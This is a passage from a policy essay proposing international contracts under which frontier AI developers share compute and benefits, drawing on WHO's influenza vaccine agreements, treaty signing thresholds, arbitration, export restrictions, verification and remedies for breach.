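All eleven countries belong to the African bloc that has been demanding binding contracts with vaccine makers in the PABS talks, but they had strong reasons to make side deals anyway. In Zambia, for example, the United States will contribute $1.52 billion over five years (Zimba, 2026, *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*). That is about $300 million a year for one country, while WHO collects $28 million a year in partnership contributions for its whole influenza scheme. A health minister with patients to treat now would find it hard to give up that much aid for a better claim to vaccines in a future pandemic.

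The side deals were also much quicker. Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* shows that all eleven countries signed their health deals within twelve weeks of one another, between 5 December 2025 and 26 February 2026. WHO's members are still negotiating the PABS annex.

Countries that refused the sample terms did not necessarily lose the aid. Kenya was the first to sign a health deal, but it says it signed no agreement on samples. Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reports that Kenya will share data on request if its regulators approve and the data relates to work the United States supports. Tanzania also says it made no agreement on samples. Zambia signed in October 2026, after the United States agreed to drop the clauses on samples and patient data. The eleven might have gotten the same concession, especially if they had asked together.

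The Elders, a group of former leaders, warned that such deals could "fragment multilateral arrangements" for pandemics (quoted in Bass, *Full Text of America First Global Health Strategy Specimen Sharing Agreement*). It is too early to measure any damage.

A home state could break up an AI regime based on market access in the same way, by offering members aid or free compute in return for exempting its companies. The members could agree that any of them may accept bilateral benefits but none may waive the contract in exchange, and that any member that did would lose its share of the pool. They should agree to this before the first offer arrives, while no member has an offer to turn down.

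The rule might not hold a country that depends on $300 million a year in aid, since its share of the pool would probably be smaller than the aid. A regime based on market access should therefore rely mainly on members with large markets and little need for aid, and treat other members' leverage as a bonus.

### One contract for five to ten developers

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on American regulation, counts roughly five frontier developers. Belfield estimates that international rules would have to cover five to ten companies. A regime can easily talk to so few companies, but it needs each one enough that any of them could ask for special terms.

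#### A uniform offer

The simplest approach is to publish one contract and let developers sign when they like. Every signatory then has the same duties, but the first one has to bear them while its rivals don't. The MIRI team writes in its plan for a halt that companies following the rules can lose business to those in countries outside the agreement, so they lobby against joining, and the reluctance spreads.

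Suppose that there are five developers. The contract costs each signatory 2 a year, plus another 2 in lost business for every rival that hasn't signed. If u is the number of such rivals, signing costs

2 + 2u

A developer that refuses loses the input, which costs it 5.

| Rivals that have signed | Cost of signing | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
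| 4 | 2 | 5 |

If all five signed, each would pay only 2. But no developer wants to sign until three others have, so the contract may get no signatures, even though its terms are acceptable.

#### A contract that waits for enough signatures

The regime could solve this by having the contract take effect only once four developers have signed. A signatory would then have at most one unsigned rival and lose at most 4, and would not be bound while it waited for the others. Treaties often work this way. The Paris Agreement on climate change took effect after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined.

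The disadvantage is that developers can block the contract by staying out. Suppose that three have signed and the contract needs a fourth. The fourth developer pays 4 if it signs, but if it refuses, the contract never starts and the developer pays nothing and keeps the input. It will probably refuse. A threshold deals with the fear of being the only one to sign, but it doesn't make anyone want to pay.

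So the regime also needs a deadline, with a penalty for missing it that is worse than signing. Member states could pass laws that charge every developer selling in their markets if too few have signed by then. If the charge cost each developer 5, the fourth developer would rather sign and pay 4. Once the contract was in force, the fifth would rather sign and pay 2 than lose the input. Signing would never cost a developer more than holding out, whatever its rivals did.

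The regime should also avoid making any single developer indispensable. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001, the treaty couldn't reach its threshold for taking effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, some months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Requiring any four of five developers to sign the AI contract would prevent any one of them from demanding a similar concession, whereas requiring signatures from developers with 70% of the group's compute would let any company with more than 30% do so.

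Chinese developers make the threshold harder to set. American developers will ask whether their Chinese rivals have to sign too. But if the threshold required signatures from both countries, either government could block the contract by forbidding its companies to sign. The regime could instead count signatures from any country toward the threshold and bar developers that haven't signed from its members' markets. Chinese companies that didn't sign could still undercut signatories in other markets.

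#### Separate deals

Negotiating a separate deal with each developer is the quickest way to get a first signature. The regime could start with the most willing developer and adapt the duties to what each company has, such as by taking compute from Google and money from a developer that rents the chips it uses. But later developers would have an incentive to wait and ask for more. Terms can also diverge quickly, as they did in the American agreements on pathogen samples, even when every country starts from the same template.

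A clause that extends any concession won by one signatory to all the others would limit bargaining for special terms. With five signatories, the regime would have to grant each concession five times, which gives its negotiators a good reason to refuse. The same clause would prevent the regime from rewarding early signatories with a lower rate, unless it included an exception.

The best choice is probably a uniform contract with a threshold, a deadline and a charge on every developer if the deadline passes.

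### Which governments could go first

A regime based on market access could start with a few large markets, such as India, Brazil and the European Union, whereas one based on chips can't start without the United States. The governments of those markets would first agree on the text, a body to sign for them, the rule against waivers and the charge for missing a deadline. They would then ask the home states to tolerate the contract, which is much less than asking them to join. They would open it to developers only after that. Smaller countries could join at any point, and holders of chips could join later if they came to want the safety cooperation that O'Keefe and Belfield describe.

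The European Union has the largest market of the three but would be the hardest to recruit, because it opposed the developing countries' standard contracts in the pandemic talks.

AI politics in the home states is currently about safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None is law. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills address the risks of AI but not who gets the benefits.

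The MONITOR Act would have the most effect on a future contract, because it requires every American developer to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Congress could make benefit-sharing a condition of release, although it could just as easily impose the duty by law, without a contract. The White House can also put pressure on developers without waiting for Congress, and has given them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

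International oversight has less support in Washington. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a "global compact on AI" at the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, the Trump administration strongly opposed any such oversight, according to Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI*. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which came out of the G20's September meeting in North Carolina, is about productivity and economic growth.

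Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and wants it to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check how they manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The last aim comes closest to benefit-sharing, but it doesn't specify who should receive the benefits.

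The plan doesn't bind developers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has asked them to be transparent and offered them help with testing from Britain's AI Security Institute. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. British ministers are therefore relying on a compact that the United States could block, since the G20 works by consensus.

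The G20 brings together the two main home states and several of the countries most likely to want a share of the benefits, including India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Its statements aren't legally binding, but neither is the resolution behind WHO's influenza contracts. A sentence in the Manchester Compact accepting benefit-sharing contracts as legitimate would give a smaller group of states a basis for their own contracts and make it more awkward for a home state to punish those states. When WHO turned its resolution into contracts, it had viruses to offer from a network of laboratories. The smaller group would have to offer access to its markets instead, and only to developers that sign.

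## Making the contract hold when it is called on

Once developers have signed, the regime has to be ready for one of them to break its promise. If a flu pandemic begins and a manufacturer that promised WHO 8% of its vaccine sends none, for example, WHO has to notice, establish that the company is at fault, and get the doses or a substitute while people still need them.

### Taking a vaccine maker to arbitration

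Under the model SMTA2, the two sides first try to settle a dispute by negotiation or another non-binding method. If that fails, the dispute goes to binding arbitration "on conditions that are mutually agreed by the parties". WHO's text doesn't specify who chooses the arbitrators, where they sit or which country's law they apply. If a company and WHO haven't agreed on these points in advance, the company can argue about them for months while its paying customers receive the vaccine.

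More than 170 countries have agreed under the New York Convention of 1958 to enforce foreign arbitration awards, so WHO could win an arbitration in Geneva and collect from a company's assets in Germany. But a court can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its own country's public policy, as an order to ship vaccine abroad against the government's wishes might well do.

The SMTA2 also preserves WHO's immunity from national courts, so a company that didn't get its viruses couldn't sue WHO at home and would depend on arbitration too. Vaccine makers can accept this because they pay nothing for each shipment. An AI developer that owes hundreds of millions of dollars a year will want to know that it can enforce the regime's side of the contract. The regime's organisation should therefore agree at signing to waive its immunity so that an arbitration award can be enforced against it.

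The European Union's dispute with AstraZeneca shows how slow legal remedies can be, even for a rich buyer. In January 2021 the company announced that it would deliver far fewer COVID-19 vaccine doses than planned. It had promised its "Best Reasonable Efforts" to manufacture in the EU and Britain. The law firm Browne Jacobson pointed out that this clause didn't itself oblige the company to supply any given amount. The European Commission sued in Brussels in April. In June the court ordered 50 million more doses by late September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose. AstraZeneca had already delivered most of them by the time of the ruling.

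A promise of a set percentage of output is easier to enforce than a promise of effort. Some arbitration procedures are also faster than a court. For example, under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator normally has 15 days to issue an order. An AI contract with an emergency reserve should include a similar procedure from the start.

### Rourke's criticism and WHO's reply

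Rourke (2019) concluded that the Framework and its contracts secure access to viruses better than they secure benefits, because the company can receive the virus before a pandemic or early in one, while the vaccine comes later. The company owes that vaccine to WHO. The country that supplied the virus has no contract with the company, so it can't bring a claim if the vaccine never arrives, and supplying the sample doesn't entitle it to any of WHO's doses.

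Rawlings and colleagues, who are WHO staff, don't answer Rourke directly, but they stress that WHO already has binding claims on manufacturers, whereas COVAX had to rely on pooled purchases and donations. WHO also holds the claim for all recipients, which may help them because one organisation with lawyers can pursue a drug company more easily than dozens of health ministries can.

The reply is convincing about who should hold the claim but less convincing about enforcement, because it accepts that national export rules could limit what WHO receives. A weak contract may still be better than none. The medical charity MSF (2026) argues that without binding and enforceable mechanisms, the people most affected by an outbreak often have no guarantee of getting the products developed from research on it.

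An AI contract could partly meet Rourke's objection by letting any recipient country start arbitration itself if the regime's organisation failed to act within, say, ten days of a missed delivery. The organisation might still hesitate to offend a large developer or its home state, but its hesitation would matter less.

### Why the threat is weaker after delivery

WHO can refuse to supply a virus that a company doesn't yet have. Once a pandemic begins and the company has the strain it needs, WHO can threaten to withhold only the next one. WHO hasn't always used this threat, even before supplying a virus. In the Framework's early years, only nine of the 18 pandemic vaccine makers that used WHO's laboratory network had signed an SMTA2.

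Many years can pass between the transfer of an input and demand for the product. Santos Rutschman, in *Vaccine Contracts in the Context of Pandemics and Epidemics*, gives the example of the first licensed Ebola vaccine. Canada's public sector licensed the rights to a small American company in 2007, but the vaccine attracted little commercial interest until the large outbreak of 2014–16. It reached the market in 2019.

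When the time comes to deliver, the company faces a different calculation from the one it made at signing. It will keep its promise if

K ≤ nG + qD

where K is the cost of delivering, n is the number of years the contract would still run, G is what the company gains each year from staying in it, q is the chance that it would have to pay damages, and D is the amount. The signing rule uses the expected cost of an emergency, but K is the full cost of one that has already happened.

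Suppose the developer with a million chips from the earlier example owes only the emergency reserve of a tenth of its capacity. Signing saves it $0.4 billion a year. With one emergency expected every twenty years, the reserve costs it an average of $0.2 billion a year, which leaves a G of $0.2 billion. If a year-long emergency comes with five years left on the contract, delivering the reserve costs $4 billion, while losing the contract costs only $1 billion. A 50% chance of paying $4 billion in damages would raise the expected cost of breaking the promise to $3 billion, which is still less than the cost of keeping it.

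| Promise | Cost of delivering in an emergency | Gain from staying five more years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of capacity for a year | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% of capacity for three months | $1 billion | About $1.8 billion |
| 1% of capacity all the time | $0.4 billion over a year | About $1.8 billion |

The two smaller promises hold without an arbitrator. They are less burdensome to keep, and they leave the developer with more to lose, since G rises as the expected burden falls. If a regime asks for everything a developer would agree to at signing, the developer is likely to want to break the contract later.

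A developer that rents its compute from the regime's members, or makes a fifth of its sales in their markets, would lose far more than $0.4 billion a year if they shut it out, so it would have a financial reason to keep a costlier promise.

### When the home state stops the delivery

A government may forbid a developer to deliver even when the developer is willing. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* counts 104 countries that restricted exports during COVID-19, including three major producers that put domestic supply first in different ways.

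The United States relied heavily on purchase contracts for vaccines. According to *Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships of Equitable Vaccine*, it backed six candidates and had bought over 1 billion doses by March 2021. The government gave such contracts priority ratings under the Defense Production Act (Bown, 2023). A supplier has to fill a rated order before its other orders, and the act protects it from damages if it breaks other contracts as a result. Bown finds that cross-border supply chains worsened the shortages of ingredients and equipment that held back vaccine production.

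The EU required companies to get permission to export COVID-19 vaccines, and gave it only if the shipment didn't endanger the EU's own orders. In March 2021 Italy used this rule to stop 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. India exported vaccine at first, then restricted exports when its own cases surged. Governments had behaved similarly in the 2009 flu pandemic, when Australia told the manufacturer CSL to meet Australian needs before shipping vaccine to the United States.

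WHO's agreements with vaccine makers excuse the company if a government keeps the doses, because they count embargoes, requisitions and acts of government as events beyond the company's control. The company hasn't broken its contract in that case, so WHO has nothing to take to arbitration.

Governments can also buy priority through advance contracts. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* notes that manufacturers have to honour such contracts with rich countries before they serve later buyers. Britain has one with Seqirus, part of CSL, under UKHSA's *Agreement for the reservation of manufacturing capacity* (2023). In a shortage, WHO would compete with a government that has paid for priority and may be able to block exports.

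#### The same powers over compute

All three measures would work on promised compute. A government could order cloud companies to serve its own agencies and hospitals first, require a licence for foreign use of domestic data centres, or take over the capacity. The Biden administration already used the Defense Production Act on AI companies in 2023, to make developers report on their largest training runs.

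A government can stop the supply of remote compute more easily than the supply of vaccine, because a developer provides compute hour by hour and can cut it off within minutes of receiving an order, whereas doses that are already in Nairobi can't be recalled. The developer can also restore the service just as quickly, so a short ban does less lasting damage, except to users who needed the service at the time.

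A regime could spread the reserve over data centres in several countries so that no single host could seize all of it. The developer's home state could still order the company to stop serving foreigners, and the United States claims authority over how foreign data centres use American chips. To be safe from such orders, recipients would need their own hardware and a copy of the model. Developers are least willing to hand over a copy of the model, and recipients would also have to protect it from theft.

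#### A promise from the home state

Since a company can't overrule its government, the regime needs a separate promise from the home state. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* recommends that governments negotiate export waivers before an emergency. Bown proposes that a group of countries agree to enforceable limits on vaccine export restrictions as part of a pandemic treaty.

States have been reluctant to promise that they will let companies deliver. WHO has asked governments for assurances that they would, but a government can easily withdraw an assurance under pressure. An early draft of the Pandemic Agreement listed a commitment by producing countries to help shipments through as one possible benefit, but didn't require it. The Agreement that the World Health Assembly adopted in 2025 can't bind anyone yet, because it opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts the PABS annex (WHO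 (2025)).

A home state might accept a rule that lets it cut foreign recipients' supply in a shortage, but only in proportion to its cuts at home. The North American Free Trade Agreement had such a rule for energy. If Canada restricted its oil exports, it still had to offer the United States the same share of its supply as in the previous three years. That clause lapsed when a new agreement replaced NAFTA in 2020. Under a similar clause in an AI agreement, a government that cut domestic users' compute by 20% could cut foreign recipients' compute by up to 20%. The government would keep control in an emergency, and recipients would still get most of what the developer had promised.

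### Checking that the developer delivers

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) study how governments could check that none of them is secretly training a large model. They think many such agreements could be verified with enough political will, but that most of the methods need years of research first. Benefit-sharing is easier to verify because the recipients can count what arrives. If a developer owes a health ministry 500 chips, the ministry can record how many hours the chips were available and compare its record with the developer's.

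The regime can use audited accounts for monetary commitments. For vaccines, *Beyond frictionless access* (Shao, 2026) proposes that WHO measure production with auditable figures and publish a register of the total each company has promised and delivered. An independent panel would review the evidence, and technical secrets would stay confidential. A similar register would suit AI, because outsiders can't check whether a company has delivered what it promised unless they can see the promise. Santos Rutschman found that many of the published COVID-19 vaccine contracts had passages blacked out.

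When a contract sets an obligation as a percentage, the total is the hardest figure to check. A developer that owes a tenth of its compute has a reason to understate how much it has, and it may rent from several cloud companies in different countries. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if they had access. Methods that let a chip report its own location would probably need better protection against tampering. The regime could also compare a developer's figures with its cloud bills and chipmakers' sales.

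Quality is also hard to verify. A developer could give recipients a smaller, cheaper model under the same name. Inspectors could open ordinary paid accounts and test both services with the same questions, though a developer might learn to recognise the tests. Scher and Thiergart describe a more reliable check that could use protected areas on Nvidia's chips to show that two services run the same model without revealing the model. They doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a powerful state, but the chips may be secure enough for a commercial contract.

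A developer might also claim that a fault or a surge in demand had left it with no spare capacity. The regime could check usage records to see whether the developer's paying customers had suffered the same cuts. If the developer had falsified the records, the regime would probably have to rely on employees. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of agreement, so the contract should forbid developers from punishing staff who report a breach to the regime.

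### How signatories can leave

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that an agreement limiting the compute used for training last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide what has to be true before states relax the limits. None of the treaties Finke surveys, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, sets out conditions that would end the whole treaty. A member could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could react before an outsider caught up.

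A benefit-sharing contract needs longer notice because recipients have to replace what they lose. Developers should give at least a year's notice, and the same minimum would be sensible for member states. If a country controlling the chips could leave after four months while developers had to stay for twelve, developers would owe benefits for eight months in return for an input that the regime could no longer supply.

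Fixed terms have another disadvantage. Finke warns that developers who don't expect the limits to be renewed could spend the last months preparing to expand. Under a benefit-sharing contract, they could stockpile chips. In the last year, n is also close to zero, so a developer has little to lose by breaking its promise. The regime could avoid this with a rolling five-year contract that extends by a year every year unless one side gives notice. After notice, the regime could use the remaining years to find replacements.

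A right to leave in "extraordinary" circumstances is likely to cause arguments about what counts as extraordinary. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A commercial contract can be more specific. For example, it could let a developer leave early if the regime fails to supply the input for six months, or if a member gives the input to a rival that hasn't signed.

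### What each remedy costs and prevents

Shao suggests that WHO respond to breaches in steps, from a plan to correct the problem, through recovery of unpaid money and publication of the failure, to limits on future contracts. These steps suit late payments and poor reporting. For a missed delivery in an emergency, the regime needs a remedy that works within days. For the developer with a million chips, the main options compare as follows:

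| Remedy | Cost | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending supply | Lost payments, and harm to the developer's users | Repeated small breaches | Too weak if one breach saves more than future supply is worth |
| $1 billion in escrow | About $40 million a year for the developer | Long delays before recipients get anything | Money may not buy chips in a shortage |
| Standing delivery of 1% of capacity | $30 million in a slack year, $0.4 billion in a surge | Dependence on one large, untested promise | Too little for a major emergency |
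| Duty in home-state law | Time and political effort | Refusal by the developer | The state can suspend its own law |

A regime that can suspend a developer's chip supply gives up nothing until it has to do so. Suspension may be the wrong response in an emergency, since a developer that loses its chips can't provide the compute recipients are waiting for. The regime could begin by suspending only new deliveries.

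With money in escrow, recipients don't have to wait for an arbitrator. The developer deposits $1 billion with a bank outside its home state. If deliveries stop, the panel that declares emergencies tells the bank to pay, and the developer can try to recover the money later. At the surge price of $40,000 a year per chip, $1 billion would rent 100,000 chips, the number in the smaller reserve, for three months. If the account earns 4% and the developer could have earned 8% investing in its own business, the deposit costs it $40 million a year.

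The bank should pay even if the home state has blocked the delivery. Developers will object to paying for their government's decision, but the expected cost is only $25 million a year if emergencies come once in twenty years and the government blocks delivery in half of them. Having to pay gives developers a good reason to lobby for an exemption. A government determined to stop the payment too might be able to freeze it, especially if the government is American and the money is in dollars.

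A developer might also treat the deposit as a price for getting out of its promise. KEI (2024) recommends a similar "pay-or-play" rule for vaccine technology, under which companies either share what they know or pay into a fund that buys technology. This works if money is an acceptable substitute. If recipients need the compute itself, the penalty must exceed the cost of delivering it, perhaps $1.25 billion for a reserve that costs $1 billion to provide.

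Standing deliveries are the most reliable of the four because recipients use them every day and notice at once when they stop. The example developer would supply 10,000 chips continuously, which would be too few for a large emergency but enough to keep hospitals' most important services running. Recipients would already have the accounts, software and trained staff to use a larger reserve.

A duty in home-state law gives recipients a regulator and fines to rely on if the developer refuses to deliver. The duty is least reliable when the state itself wants the compute, which is most likely in a large emergency. A regime that can't get a firm promise from the home state would do best to combine a standing delivery, a three-month reserve and a deposit large enough to replace the reserve. With such a promise, the reserve could be larger.

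### Early signs that a contract will fail

Long before an emergency, the regime can look for signs that a developer may not keep its promise. One sign is that the developer needs the input less than it did, perhaps because it is stockpiling chips, signing a long lease with a cloud company outside the regime, or moving its sales to other markets. Each of these lowers G, so the regime should re-estimate G every year and reduce the emergency duty if the developer would no longer gain by keeping its promise.

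Another sign is that a developer has promised the same capacity several times. If it has guaranteed 80% of its chips to paying customers, 15% to its home government and 10% to the regime, it has promised 105%. In a surge, it will have to break at least one of these guarantees, and probably not the government's. The contract should require developers to report all capacity guarantees, including confidential ones, to the regime's auditor.

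Drills would reveal other problems. Shao suggests that states test the pandemic contracts with simulations and outbreak exercises. An AI regime could make its yearly call on a small part of the reserve without warning and measure how long recipients wait for a usable chip. A developer that takes three weeks to supply 1,000 chips in a quiet month is unlikely to supply 100,000 in a crisis.

A home state that refuses to put an export promise in writing, or signs a priority contract for the same data centres, is also giving warning that it may later block exports or claim that capacity first.

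The regime's own conduct may be the best indicator of whether the contract will hold. Officials will be tempted to overlook a large developer's first late payment, especially if they are still trying to persuade others to sign. If they overlook it, the other signatories will expect the same leniency.
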